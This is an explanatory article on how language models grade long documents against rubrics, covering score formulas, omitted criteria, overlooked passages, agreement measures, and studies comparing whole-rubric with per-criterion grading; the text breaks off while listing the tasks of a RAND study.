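# Do language models grade completely? Omitted rubric criteria and overlooked sections in automated scoring of long documents

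## How a language model grades a document against a rubric

A rubric is a written list of what a piece of work should contain or achieve. Each item is a *criterion*, such as "the report states its sample size". Examiners use rubrics so that different people mark the same work by the same standard. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do some of this marking. A model used this way is a *grader*, although research papers more often say "LLM judge" or "verifier". It reads the document together with the rubric and returns a *verdict* on each criterion, and ordinary software turns the verdicts into a score.

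Rubrics come from educational testing. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys their use with language models and names four properties that define a rubric: its criteria are explicit, their relation to one another is stated, each criterion is self-contained, and another evaluator could repeat the check for each. A rubric can have all four properties and still produce a poor grade, because the grader may not apply all of it. The survey therefore treats applying a rubric faithfully as a separate problem from constructing it well.

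Essay marking is the oldest use. Software scored essays long before language models existed, at first from text features that researchers picked by hand. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026) ran 15 openly available models on 631 German-language student responses in economics and medicine, with 103 criteria. *New AI tool helps teachers mark geography essays* (Tushara, 2026) describes Markly, a classroom system from Singapore's education ministry that suggests feedback, which teachers review, edit or reject before students see it. In medicine, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, had 20 clinicians write 1,646 rubrics for 823 clinical cases, and a language model then applied them to notes drafted by another AI system. Benchmarks for "deep research" agents, which search the web and write long reports,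 also grade against rubrics. *LIFESEARCH* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) has 203 tasks and 4,014 criteria, or about 20 per report.

Rubric scores are also used to train models. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used them as rewards in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards outputs with higher scores. A grader's gaps matter more during training, because the model isn't rewarded for meeting a requirement that the grader fails to check.

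### From verdicts to a score

The grader in LIFESEARCH receives the research question, the finished report and one criterion, with labels that mark it, for example, as a must or a bonus. Its instructions allow a pass only if the report contains content that clearly covers the requirement, and they warn against being lenient towards long or well-structured reports. It returns "true" or "false" and a reason of at most 30 words.

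Software then combines the verdicts. If criterion *i* has weight *w* and verdict *v* (1 for met, 0 for not met), the score of a report with *n* criteria is

$$S = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i v_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i}$$

that is, the sum of weight times verdict, divided by the sum of the weights. Wang and colleagues, Shah and colleagues and Gunjal and colleagues all use this formula, though the clinical version also allows verdicts between 0 and 1 for partial satisfaction.

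The weights can change the score substantially. One LIFESEARCH report, on the workflow software Dify, met 14 of its 18 criteria, or 78%, but scored only 60.38% because the four failed criteria carried about 40% of the weight. One of the four required the report to say that a workflow can start from either user input or an automatic trigger, and that the two are mutually exclusive. The report gave both options but didn't mention that they were mutually exclusive, so the grader marked the criterion as failed.

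Some rubrics also contain penalties. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a scheme in which a criterion for behaviour to avoid has a negative weight, only the positive weights count in the denominator, and the software clips the result to the range from 0 to 1. A response that earns 7 of 10 positive points and commits a fault worth −2 therefore scores 50%. The same paper points out that adding up verdicts has a weakness, because criteria can compensate for one another. A report that fails a critical criterion of weight 3 can make up the loss by meeting three easy ones of weight 1.

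### What goes into one request

In *holistic grading*, the grader returns one overall judgement, such as a mark from 1 to 10, instead of a verdict on each criterion. It may still see the rubric. Gunjal and colleagues tested a version they call implicit aggregation, in which the prompt lists every criterion with its importance and the model combines them into one number. Nobody can tell from that number which criteria the model considered.

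In *whole-rubric grading*, the model receives the document and all the criteria in a single request and returns a verdict on each criterion. In *per-criterion grading*, it receives the document with one criterion per request, so it reads the document 20 times for a rubric of 20 criteria. LIFESEARCH uses per-criterion grading, as does the system for clinical notes in *Objectify, Don't Delete* (2026), whose graders must extract quotations from the note or the transcript before they decide.

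These terms describe the request, whereas Chen and colleagues classify the rubric. An "analytic" rubric has a separate scale for each of several dimensions, and an "atomic" one breaks quality down into yes/no statements. Either kind can be sent in one request or in many. Their survey cites evidence that splitting a rubric finely can make omissions harder to detect.

### Five ways in which a grade can be incomplete

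The examples below use an invented 12,000-word report on a free school-meals programme. It has six sections of about 2,000 words each: background, methods, results, costs, limitations and recommendations. The rubric has 20 yes/no criteria of equal weight, and the report meets 12 of them, so the correct score is 12/20, or 60%. In each example, one thing goes wrong and every other verdict is correct.

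A *missing verdict* is a criterion for which the grader returns no usable answer. Suppose the grader returns verdicts on 19 of 20 criteria, 11 of them passes, and nothing on criterion 17, "the report names its funder", which the report meets. The score then depends on how the software treats the gap. If it counts the gap as a fail, the report gets 11/20, or 55%. If it drops the criterion from both sums, the report gets 11/19, or 58%.

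The grader may also *check only part of a criterion*. This can happen with a compound criterion, which has several conditions that must all hold, such as "the report states its sample size and the dates of data collection". The methods section gives the sample size but no dates, so the correct verdict is "not met". A grader that checks only the sample size returns "met", which raises the score to 65%.

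An *overlooked passage* is text in the document that should affect a verdict but doesn't. Another criterion reads "the report says how many schools left the study", and a single sentence in the middle of the costs section gives the number. The grader misses the sentence and returns "not met", which lowers the score to 55%. Overlooking a passage can also make the score too high, for instance if the passage contradicts a figure that the grader accepted elsewhere.

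A *content omission* is information that the document should contain but does not, and the grader may miss it. The rubric requires the report to "cover all major costs of the programme", but the costs section covers food, staff and transport and leaves out kitchen equipment. Both conditions of the compound criterion were written in the rubric, whereas here the grader has to work out what a full list would contain, either from another document or from general knowledge. If it treats the three costs as the full list, it returns "met" and the score is again 65%. Shah and colleagues require a completeness criterion in every rubric, but theirs measures completeness against the transcript of the consultation, so the grader has a text to check.

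Finally, a *rubric gap* is a quality that matters for the task but that no criterion covers. The school-meals report recommends expanding the programme although its own results show no benefit, and none of the 20 criteria covers whether the recommendations follow from the results. The grader judges all 20 criteria correctly and gives the report 60%, with no deduction for this flaw. Longer rubrics reduce this problem but do not eliminate it. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that for any fixed, finite set of criteria, there is some true measure of quality that the rubric does not predict at all.

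A missing verdict is the only fault visible in the grader's output, because software can count the verdicts and find fewer than 20. In the other four cases, the output contains 20 well-formed verdicts, so someone has to check the document or the task to find the fault. A written reason may contain a clue, such as a mention of the sample size but no dates, but the reader will notice it only by comparing the reason with the criterion.

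The total is also a poor guide, because errors can cancel. A grader that wrongly passes the compound criterion and overlooks the sentence about the schools gets two verdicts wrong but still reports the correct total of 60%. Similarly, *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) reports that a model's content marks on one dataset averaged only 0.18 above the human marks but agreed poorly with them on individual essays.

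### Measuring a grader's errors

To find hidden errors, researchers compare the grader's verdicts with reference verdicts, usually from qualified people. Several measures summarise the comparison, and they can rank the same graders differently.

Each unmet criterion counts as a fault, so the school-meals report has 8 faults and meets the other 12 criteria. If a grader reports 5 of the 8 faults and one that does not exist, it agrees with the reference on 16 of 20 criteria (80%) and gives the report 14/20 (70%).

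The *detection rate* is the share of real faults that the grader reports, here 5/8, or 62.5%. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound items that it reports as faults, here 1/12, or 8.3%. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the detection rate and the share of sound items that the grader passes, here (62.5% + 91.7%)/2, or about 77%.

*Macro-F1* is the average of the F1 scores for the two verdicts. A verdict's F1 is twice the number of times it was used correctly, divided by that doubled number plus the total number of errors. F1 is 10/(10 + 4), or 0.71, for "not met" and 22/(22 + 4), or 0.85, for "met", so macro-F1 is 0.78.

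*Cohen's kappa* corrects raw agreement for luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is the observed agreement and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the agreement expected by chance. The reference has 60% of criteria met and the grader passes 70%, so by chance the two would agree on "met" in 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of cases and on "not met" in 0.4 × 0.3 = 12%. *p<sub>e</sub>* is therefore 0.54, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.54)/(1 − 0.54), or 0.57. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The correction can be large. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, calculated that 85% raw agreement on MT-Bench, a set of human preferences between chatbot answers, corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48.

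For comparison, the table also includes a grader that marks every criterion "met" and the first grader applied to a large batch of better reports, in which only 5% of criteria are unmet. The first grader's two error rates are the same in both cases.

| Measure | Example grader | Grader that passes everything | Example grader, 5% of criteria unmet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 80% | 60% | 90% |
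| Detection rate | 62.5% | 0% | 62.5% |
| False-alarm rate | 8.3% | 0% | 8.3% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.57 | 0 | 0.34 |

In the last column the grader is no better or worse, but raw agreement rises while macro-F1 and kappa fall. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends balanced accuracy for this reason. It compares two graders on 1,000 items, of which 83 are violations. The first finds 63 violations with 133 false alarms, and the second finds 47 with 69 false alarms. The second grader scores higher on raw accuracy and macro-F1, but the first scores higher on balanced accuracy, 0.81 to 0.75. In a study of what graders miss, the detection rate is still worth checking separately, because a small number of false alarms can offset a low detection rate in the average.

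Collot and colleagues also show how the two error rates distort a score. The share of criteria that a grader reports as unmet equals the detection rate times the share that are truly unmet, plus the false-alarm rate times the share that are met. For the school-meals report that is 0.625 × 0.4 + 0.083 × 0.6, or 30%, which accounts for the score of 70%. Differences between documents shrink too, because they are multiplied by the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. For this grader that is 0.54, so two reports that are truly 20 points apart would on average appear about 11 points apart.

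### Reliability and validity

A grader is *reliable* if it gives the same answer when it repeats the task, and *valid* if the answer is right. Christodoulou and Wheadon (2026), in *The black box of AI assessment*, give the example of a ten-word spelling test. Different markers would agree on every score, but the scores would be a poor measure of how well a pupil writes.

A language model can grade consistently and still be wrong fairly often. Wang and colleagues ran candidate graders three times on 402 criteria with human reference verdicts. Gemini 3.5 Flash, with its reasoning switched off, gave identical verdicts in all three runs on 99.0% of the criteria but matched the human verdict on only 75.62%. A majority vote over the three runs improved no candidate by more than 0.42 percentage points. Voting can correct random errors, but it doesn't help when a grader overlooks the same sentence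 in the costs section in every run.

Shah and colleagues found a median difference of zero between repeated scorings with the clinicians' rubrics, and concluded that score differences between versions of their note-writing system reflect real differences in quality. The stability makes random variation an unlikely explanation for those differences, but the grader could still have missed the same things in every run.

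Changing the document is a more direct test of validity. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) set two conditions for a valid grader: its verdict must stay the same when an edit preserves the quality being judged, and must change when a small edit alters that quality. Graders that did well on the first condition scored 0.945 for stability but only 0.319 for responsiveness.

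## Criteria that receive no score

Researchers can measure how often graders omit scores by counting the scores they return. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, while testing an AI coach that gives feedback to dental hygiene students. They used two small language models, each trained on three different amounts of data, and the six resulting versions each answered 200 scenarios, for a total of 1,200 responses. Five graders scored every response on seven qualities: correctness, completeness, faithfulness to the scenario, relevance, instruction following, safety, and whether it contained invented information. Each grader should have returned 8,400 scores.

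| Grader | Missing scores | Responses with at least one gap | Scores off the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 137 (1.6%) | 125 (10.4%) | 123 (1.5%) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 54 (0.6%) | 53 (4.4%) | 671 (8.0%) |
| Granite-4.2-30B | 7 (0.1%) | 7 (0.6%) | 181 (2.2%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column counts scores that fell between the permitted levels, for example 0.6 on a scale with steps of 0.25. DeShong and colleagues rounded these to the nearest level, which changed no grader's average on any quality by more than 0.015. The two graders with no missing scores ran through commercial chat interfaces and the other three ran on local hardware, so their zeros may not be comparable with the other graders' figures.

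Of Gemma's 137 missing scores, 57 were for correctness and 50 for completeness, and scores were missing more often when the prompt was longer. These two patterns may have one cause, because only the correctness and completeness prompts include a reference answer, which makes them longer. The length limit cut off 35 responses, nearly all of which had run on into repeated, unrelated or fabricated text. Gemma gave no completeness score to 5 of these 35 (14%), compared with 50 of all 1,200 responses (4%). Qwen's missing scores were most often for instruction following (25 of 54), and 19 of those 25 were for responses from the smaller Qwen model.

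The local graders ran at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most likely next word. When DeShong and colleagues reran the missing items, the same gaps came back, and they concluded that the graders had trouble parsing these responses rather than skipping them. The rerun shows that the gaps are systematic but not what caused them, because a grader that skips an item at temperature 0 will probably skip it again. The prompts are better evidence for their conclusion, because the paper prints a separate one for each quality. The grader therefore apparently had to return only one score at a time and had no list of criteria from which it could omit one. For the same reason, the 1.6% does not estimate how many criteria a grader drops when it receives a whole rubric at once.

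### What a gap does to the score

The school-meals report meets 12 of 20 criteria, so its correct score is 60%. Suppose the grader returns no verdict on four criteria, one of which the report meets, and judges the other 16 correctly, finding 11 of them met. If the software leaves out the four missing verdicts, the score is 11/16, or 68.75%. If it counts them as failures, the score is 11/20, or 55%. The two rules give scores almost 14 points apart for the same verdicts.

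In general, let *M* be the number of criteria that the report meets out of *N*, and let *m* be the number of missing verdicts, of which *k* belong to criteria that the report meets. With equal weights, the two scores are

$$S_{\text{drop}} = \frac{M-k}{N-m} \qquad\qquad S_{\text{fail}} = \frac{M-k}{N}$$

| Missing criteria that the report meets (of 4) | Gaps dropped | Gaps counted as failures |
|---|---|---|
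| 0 | 75% | 60% |
| 1 | 68.75% | 55% |
| 2 | 62.5% | 50% |
| 3 | 56.25% | 45% |
| 4 | 50% | 40% |

Dropping unscored criteria gives the right score only if the report meets them at the same rate as the others. The score is too high when the gaps fall on the report's weak points, which is a realistic worry if damaged text causes more gaps, as it did with Gemma. DeShong and colleagues dropped their gaps by comparing graders only on responses that all five had scored, between 378 and 400 of 400 for each quality, and they note that their results describe only those responses.

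Counting missing verdicts as "not met" can raise the score only if the rubric includes penalties, which are criteria with negative weights. Suppose a rubric deducts two points if the report names individual children. If the verdict on that criterion is missing and the software records "not met", it deducts nothing, even if the report does name them.

The choice also matters in training. *RuACT* (2026) trains language models on rubric scores, and one of its baselines leaves missing verdicts out of both sums. Under that rule, two identical responses that meet 12 of 20 criteria earn rewards of 60% and 63% if the grader returns all 20 verdicts for the first but omits one failed criterion for the second. This kind of training compares responses to the same question, so the model would learn from a difference caused only by the grader's omission.

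A more careful method accounts for which items are missing. Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) faced a similar problem in *GIM*, a benchmark of 820 reasoning problems, but with whole answers rather than scores for single criteria. Some answers came back empty or cut off for technical reasons. They used item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates ability and the difficulty of each problem together. It leaves out missing answers and adjusts for the difficulty of the remaining problems. GPT 5.4 at its highest reasoning setting failed to deliver 2.3% of its answers, which pulled its plain average below that of the next setting down. The adjusted estimate ranked the highest setting above the lower one again. This method needs many answers to the same problems (the study had 53 model configurations), so it doesn't help with a rubric written for a single report.

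### How rare gaps make many grades incomplete

If each verdict goes missing with probability *p*, independently of the others, the share of documents with at least one gap among *n* criteria is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

For Gemma, *p* is 137/8,400, or 1.63%. With seven scores per response, the formula gives 10.9% of grades incomplete, close to the observed 10.4%. For Qwen it gives 4.4%, as observed. At the same rates, with a rubric of 20 criteria, 28% of Gemma's grades and 12% of Qwen's would be incomplete. With 100 criteria, the shares would be 81% and 48%.

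The assumption that gaps are independent worked well for seven separately requested scores, but it may not hold elsewhere. One overlong document can cause several gaps at once, and in whole-rubric grading a single malformed reply can lose all 20 verdicts. When gaps cluster like this, fewer grades are incomplete, but each is missing more verdicts. With 20 criteria and an average omission rate of 1.63%, the share of incomplete grades could be anywhere from 1.63%, if every gap falls in the same few documents, to 33%, if no document has more than one. The rate may also change with the length of the rubric, in which case figures from a seven-item study would not apply directly to rubrics of other lengths.

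### Why longer rubrics may produce more gaps

In whole-rubric grading, each criterion is in effect an instruction to check something and report the result. Several research groups have tested how well models follow many instructions at once, but in writing tasks rather than grading. The models write or rewrite a text, and a program checks how many of the instructions they followed.

IFScale, a 2025 benchmark by Jaroslawicz and colleagues, tested the largest number of instructions. According to Kutomanov's *Instruction Capacity* (2026), 20 models had to write a business report containing between 10 and 500 prescribed words. The best model included only 68% of the words when there were 500. Some models, such as o3, were almost flawless up to a certain number and then deteriorated quickly, while others declined steadily from the start. At 150 to 200 instructions, models missed words late in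 the list noticeably more often than early ones. Those models are now old, but IFScale is useful here because it distinguished between types of error, and most errors at high numbers of instructions were omissions.

*When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki et al., 2025) introduced ManyIFEval, a smaller and better controlled benchmark. It combines 216 writing tasks with 1 to 10 compatible instructions each, such as a length limit or a required keyword. GPT-4o followed 94% of instructions when given one at a time and 85% when given ten, but it followed all ten in only 21% of its answers. Most of that drop comes from compounding, since 0.85 to the tenth power is about 0.20. The benchmark records only whether the model followed each instruction, so it doesn't distinguish instructions the model forgot from those it tried and failed to follow.

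Newer models can follow more instructions, but they also become less likely to follow all of them as the number grows. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) asked five models to write short essays while following 10 to 160 rules, most of which required or forbade particular words. Claude Sonnet 5 followed every rule in 94% of essays with 10 rules, 75% with 20, 24% with 40 and none with 80. No model followed all 80 rules in more than 2% of essays.

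Compounding alone does not explain these results. If the rules failed independently, Sonnet's figures would correspond to a per-rule failure rate of about 0.6% with 10 rules, 1.4% with 20 and 3.5% with 40. The rate rose even though the average rule was easier in the longer lists, since every list included five harder rules on structure, which made up a smaller share of the longer ones. Adding rules therefore seems to have made each one more likely to fail. If verdicts behaved the same way, doubling the length of a rubric would more than double the number of criteria left without a score.

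There is reason to doubt that they do, because instructions about one text compete with each other, since every required word has to fit into the same essay. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy, 2025) found that tension and conflict between instructions are an important factor in the decline. The pool of 22 program-checked instructions in the benchmark *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) includes both "at most 50 words" and "at least 150 words", so results from such a pool depend on which instructions are combined. Verdicts on a rubric do not compete in this way. The grader can report both whether the school-meals report names its funder and whether it states its sample size, because neither answer affects the other.

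In Kutomanov's own experiment, the instructions don't compete with each other. The model must rewrite a meaningless stream of words using a list of rules such as "replace *lake* with *stone*". Each rule affects only its own word, and a program can determine the right word for every position. Across 642,430 replacements, GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, could handle about 37 or 38 rules while getting 95% of replacements right. When every word in the text had to be replaced, the limit was 18 or 19. Accuracy therefore declines as rules are added even when they don't interfere with each other, which makes this experiment the closest parallel to a long rubric. However, copying words requires no judgement, so the limit of 37 rules is weak evidence of how many criteria a grader can handle. Kutomanov classifies errors by how badly they damage the structure of the output, and counts a word that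 the model failed to replace the same as one that it replaced wrongly.

The length of the reply may also matter, because a grader that gives a reason for every verdict writes more with each added criterion. Kutomanov cites LongGenBench, a benchmark in which models write long texts in prescribed parts, such as a diary with an entry for each week. Qwen2-72B wrote 94.3% of the parts when the task called for 16,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and 66.2% at 32,000. A list of 20 verdicts is far shorter than these texts, but verdicts with reasons for several hundred criteria might not be.

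Eliav also observed that, with 40 or more rules written as prose or as a table, Gemini 3.5 Flash often returned no essay, only the end of what looked like its private check of the rules. A grader that failed this way would lose every verdict in the request.

None of these experiments counts missing verdicts, so they make it plausible that omissions increase with rubric length but do not show it. A direct test would use rubrics of 10, 20, 40 and 80 criteria on the same documents and count how many verdicts the grader returns for each rubric.

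### Getting a verdict on every criterion

The most direct remedy is to require a field for each criterion in the response format. Patel and colleagues send one criterion per request, with a schema (a formal description of the reply) that requires an explanation, a score from 0 to 1 and a confidence from 0 to 1. Where the provider enforces the schema, software blocks any next word that would break the format, so a finished reply always contains a score. A schema can also restrict the permitted values, which would have prevented Qwen's 671 off-scale scores.

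RuACT applies the idea to a whole rubric. Its prompt requires exactly one entry per numbered criterion, each with the value "PRESENT" or "NOT_PRESENT", and tells the grader to check the number of entries before responding. This offers less protection than an enforced schema, because the grader can fail to follow an instruction in a prompt. RuACT does not report how often its grader complied.

Ordinary software should therefore count the scores, and it should compare criterion numbers as well as totals, since a reply with two scores for criterion 16 and none for criterion 17 still has 20 entries. DeShong and colleagues check for missing scores, off-scale scores, duplicated columns and graders that give every response the same score. Their rule is to repair, rerun or flag any problem they find.

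Patel and colleagues repeat a failed grading request up to three times, with growing pauses, which deals with temporary faults such as time-outs and overloaded servers. Rerunning did not work for the dental graders, where the same request at temperature 0 produced the same gap. A useful retry would have to change something, such as the temperature, prompt length or grader, although DeShong and colleagues did not test any of these. Changing the grader makes scores harder to compare, because graders differ in strictness. On the same coaching responses, correctness scores averaged 0.73 from GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.95 from Granite. Filling Sol's gaps with Granite's scores would favour the documents with the most gaps.

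If retries fail, the grade should show which criteria have no score. The grader needs a "cannot assess" option to distinguish criteria it could not judge from criteria the document fails. The school-meals report would then have 11 criteria met, 5 not met and 4 not assessed, so its score could be anywhere from 55% to 75%. A person could assess the remaining four criteria.

GIM instead requires a grader without enough information to judge a criterion to return 0.0, the same score as for a criterion that is not met at all. Its formula also lowers the total when the grader is unsure, because it multiplies each score by the grader's confidence before adding the scores and dividing by the full number of criteria. A criterion that the grader considers fully met, with a confidence of 0.7, adds only 0.7 to the sum. Every criterion gets a number, but a low total can mean either a weak answer or an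 unsure grader.

Graders that are allowed to abstain may do so even when the answer is in the document. Eliav placed invented facts in a long text and asked models to confirm a false version of them. The text contained the true value, so the right response was a correction. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer in 0% of cases with about 2,000 tokens of text and in 90% with about 128,000. Sonnet 5 went from 15% to 79% between 2,000 and 512,000 tokens. A grader that behaved like this would mark more criteria "cannot assess" as documents grew longer, more because it had difficulty with length than because information was missing. Even so, a missing score is easier to deal with than a guess, because someone can see it and follow it up.

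Requiring a verdict for every criterion makes it harder to notice when the grader has overlooked one. A schema controls only the form of the reply, not what the grader reads or compares beforehand. If the grader never finds the sentence about schools leaving the study, it must still enter "met" or "not met" for that criterion, and the software will accept either. The verdict may be wrong, but it looks like any other. Requiring an explanation does not prevent this, because the grader can also write one without having looked.

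The dental study suggests that a grader can return nearly every score and still overlook part of a response. Granite had the fewest missing scores of the three local graders, 7 out of 8,400. Yet it gave the 35 cut-off responses, most of which trailed off into repeated or unrelated text, an average relevance of 0.98, against 0.99 for intact responses from the same models. The other four graders gave them between 0.44 and 0.63. Granite seems not to have taken the stray text into account when scoring relevance, although it did mark the responses down for instruction following, and no dental expert has scored them. GPT-6.1 Sol had no missing scores but rated the cut-off responses slightly more complete than the intact ones, 0.81 to 0.78.

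## Grading the whole rubric at once or one criterion at a time

Grading one criterion per request makes a missing verdict easy to notice, because each request either returns a verdict or doesn't. A grader given 20 criteria in one request may skip some of them. The criteria may also interfere with one another, and an overall impression may pull all the verdicts in the same direction, a problem long known in human raters as the *halo effect*.

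Grading one criterion at a time costs more, and researchers disagree on whether it gives better results. In one benchmark, individual verdicts were 7 to 12 percentage points more accurate when each criterion had its own request. A study from RAND, an American research organisation, recommends putting the whole rubric in one request.

### Accuracy of single verdicts

The strongest evidence for grading one criterion at a time comes from *RUBRICEVAL*, a benchmark released by Pan, Lin and colleagues in March 2026. Each of its 3,486 items contains an instruction to a chatbot, a model's response and one criterion, such as whether a travel itinerary recommends a length of stay for every destination. The grader decides whether the response meets the criterion. The criteria come from existing benchmarks, where people wrote or checked them, and the responses are the unedited output of nine openly available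 models.

On a subset of these items, Pan and colleagues had two graders judge each response's criteria either all in one request or in separate requests, one per criterion. They also varied whether the grader wrote a reason before its verdict. The table gives balanced accuracy.

| Criteria per request | Reason first | Qwen2.5-32B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | No | 61.0% | 63.4% |
| All | Yes | 69.9% | 70.4% |
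| One | No | 69.0% | 75.5% |
| One | Yes | 77.4% | 82.2% |

Grading one criterion at a time helped both graders, and so did asking for reasons. For Qwen, a single request that asked for reasons worked about as well as separate requests that didn't, so it makes sense to try asking for reasons first, since that takes fewer requests.

However, the way Pan and colleagues built the benchmark favours grading one criterion at a time. Four models first graded each response against its full list of criteria, and the researchers kept only the criteria on which the models disagreed. Every remaining item therefore had at least one wrong verdict from full-list grading. The four models then judged these criteria one at a time. Where they now agreed, their shared verdict became the reference label, and these 2,034 items form the "easy" part of the benchmark. GPT-4.1 was one of the four, so its score on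 the easy items partly measures agreement with its own per-criterion verdicts.

The 1,452 "hard" items are a fairer test. The four models disagreed about them in both modes, and two other models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, set the labels after reading the four models' reasons. With reasons switched on, splitting gives GPT-4.1 an advantage of 16.0 points on the easy items but 4.2 on the hard ones, and gives Qwen 10.8 and 5.2. On hard items about system prompts, the standing instructions that set a chatbot's role, both graders did 4 to 6 points better with the whole list. Human annotators agreed with only 85% of the labels in a sample of 160, so the labels contain some noise. Splitting probably improves verdicts of this kind, but by less than the headline figures.

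*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison that did not select disputed items. Graders marked each criterion true or false for medical and scientific answers, in separate requests or in one "batched" request. The study covered eight settings, combining two graders (the small Qwen2.5-3B and the larger GPT-OSS-20B), two models that wrote the answers, and the two subjects. The reference verdicts were the majority vote of three stronger models. Batching lowered accuracy in seven of the eight settings, and in seven it also made the grader less likely to repeat its verdict when asked again.

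Most of the harm was to the small grader, which became more lenient. It passed more of the criteria that an answer met, but also more of those that the answer failed. The larger grader changed much less.

Part of this leniency may come from the examples in the prompts. The single-criterion prompt contains three worked examples that all end in "false", while the batched prompt contains one sample reply with three entries, two of which are "true". A small model may copy these patterns, and Zhang and colleagues did not test the two formats with matching examples.

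The verdicts also served as rewards for training. Batching made the small grader's rewards less informative, especially in science, where the share of response pairs with identical rewards rose from 32.5% to 57.0% for one trained model and from 26.3% to 63.6% for the other. Tied responses provide no signal for this kind of training. With the larger grader, ties rose by at most seven percentage points. Even so, most differences between the models trained with batched and separate grading were small, and batched grading produced the better average score in 6 of 16 comparisons.

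Putting several checks in one request can even improve accuracy. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for research reports, used GPT-5-mini to check reports' claims against the web pages they were based on. The F1 score rose from 87.3 with one claim per request to 91.6 with groups of 20 claims about the same page, and the cost fell by almost three quarters. Like a rubric criterion, each claim needed its own verdict against a shared text, so asking for many verdicts in one request does not necessarily make them less accurate.

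### Skipped criteria and the order of the list

Pan and colleagues suggest, as "a likely explanation" for their result, that a grader checking many criteria at once is more likely to miss individual ones. This is an interpretation, because their experiment measured wrong verdicts, and the accuracy figures do not separate criteria the grader never considered from those it considered carefully but judged wrongly.

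Graders rarely omit a score when the rubric is short. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), an audit of essay scoring, 12 models each scored 977 essays three times on five competencies. All of the more than 35,000 requests returned all five scores. This may not hold for rubrics with 20 or 100 criteria.

If criteria in a list interfere with one another, a criterion's place in the list might affect its verdict. Zhang and colleagues tested this by comparing how often each grader answered "true" in the two formats at different points in the rubric. For the small grader, batching increased the share of "true" verdicts everywhere, but much more at the beginning and middle of the list than near the end. The larger grader again changed little. The small grader's pattern would be unexpected if it paid less attention to later criteria, and it differs from the writing experiments with long lists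 of instructions, where models missed late items more often.

The criteria stayed in their original order, so if rubric authors tend to put the most important or most demanding criteria first, the pattern could reflect the type of criterion rather than its position. Shuffling the list and grading the same documents again would separate the two explanations. This is also an easy check for anyone using whole-rubric grading, because if a verdict changes when only the order changes, at least one of the two verdicts is wrong.

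A grader might favour score options because of where they appear in the prompt, which can list a scale from 1 to 5 or from 5 to 1. Grading one criterion at a time would not remove this effect, since each request still lists the whole scale. Reversing the scale on a sample of documents would show whether a particular grader is sensitive to the order.

### The halo effect

Halo is difficult to measure because some correlation between scores is genuine. A student who organises an essay well often has good grammar too. Sunkavalli therefore used a statistical model that predicts each score from the overall quality of the essay, the severity of the grader and the difficulty of the competency. Any correlation that remains between a grader's scores on different competencies after accounting for these factors counts as halo.

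Sunkavalli registered the hypotheses and main analyses before collecting the data. One hypothesis was that language models show more halo than trained raters. On the 977 essays, which Brazilian students had written to practise for a national exam, the models' halo averaged 0.26, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49. The corpus does not identify its human markers, so the comparison used trained raters who had scored two sets of English-language student essays. Their pooled halo was 0.15. The difference just passed the registered threshold of 0.10.

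This comparison mixed two languages and two rubrics. Sunkavalli then had the models score the same English essays on the same traits as the human raters, and analysed all the scores for each set together. The result reversed:

| Essay set | Models, range | Models, median | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP set 7 | 0.07–0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| ASAP set 8 | 0.27–0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

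No model showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the two human raters. The human values had also changed a great deal from the earlier analysis, which included only human scores and in which the same raters had values between 0.00 and 0.26. A halo value therefore depends heavily on which other raters are in the calculation, and values from different studies are not comparable. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved, and points out that the second check was not pre-registered and might not have happened if the first result had been negative.

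Separate requests appear to reduce halo, which matters more here than whether models have more of it than people. Six of the cheaper models scored 125 of the Brazilian essays again with one request per competency. Their median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, with decreases in five of the six. This test was also exploratory, but it compared the same models on the same essays, so it avoids the problem of mismatched rubrics.

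Less halo does not necessarily mean more accurate scores. Random noise also weakens the correlation between scores, so a grader that became more erratic in separate requests would appear to have less halo. Comparing the scores with human marks on each competency would show whether accuracy improved, but Sunkavalli reports only the change in halo.

### The RAND study

Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, the RAND study, measured how close a grader's total came to the score that experts gave. Their measure is the mean absolute error, the average distance between the two scores, as a percentage of the scale. They used four tasks:

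- PERSUADE has 235 argumentative school essays with a single score from 1 to 6.
- HarmBench has 596 responses to harmful requests, scored from 0 to 3 by how far the model complied.
- BioTAQ has 48 long answers about biology, each with its own list of 1 to 22 required items.
- TwistDNA has 70 logs of AI agents trying to order DNA online, scored from 0 to 6.

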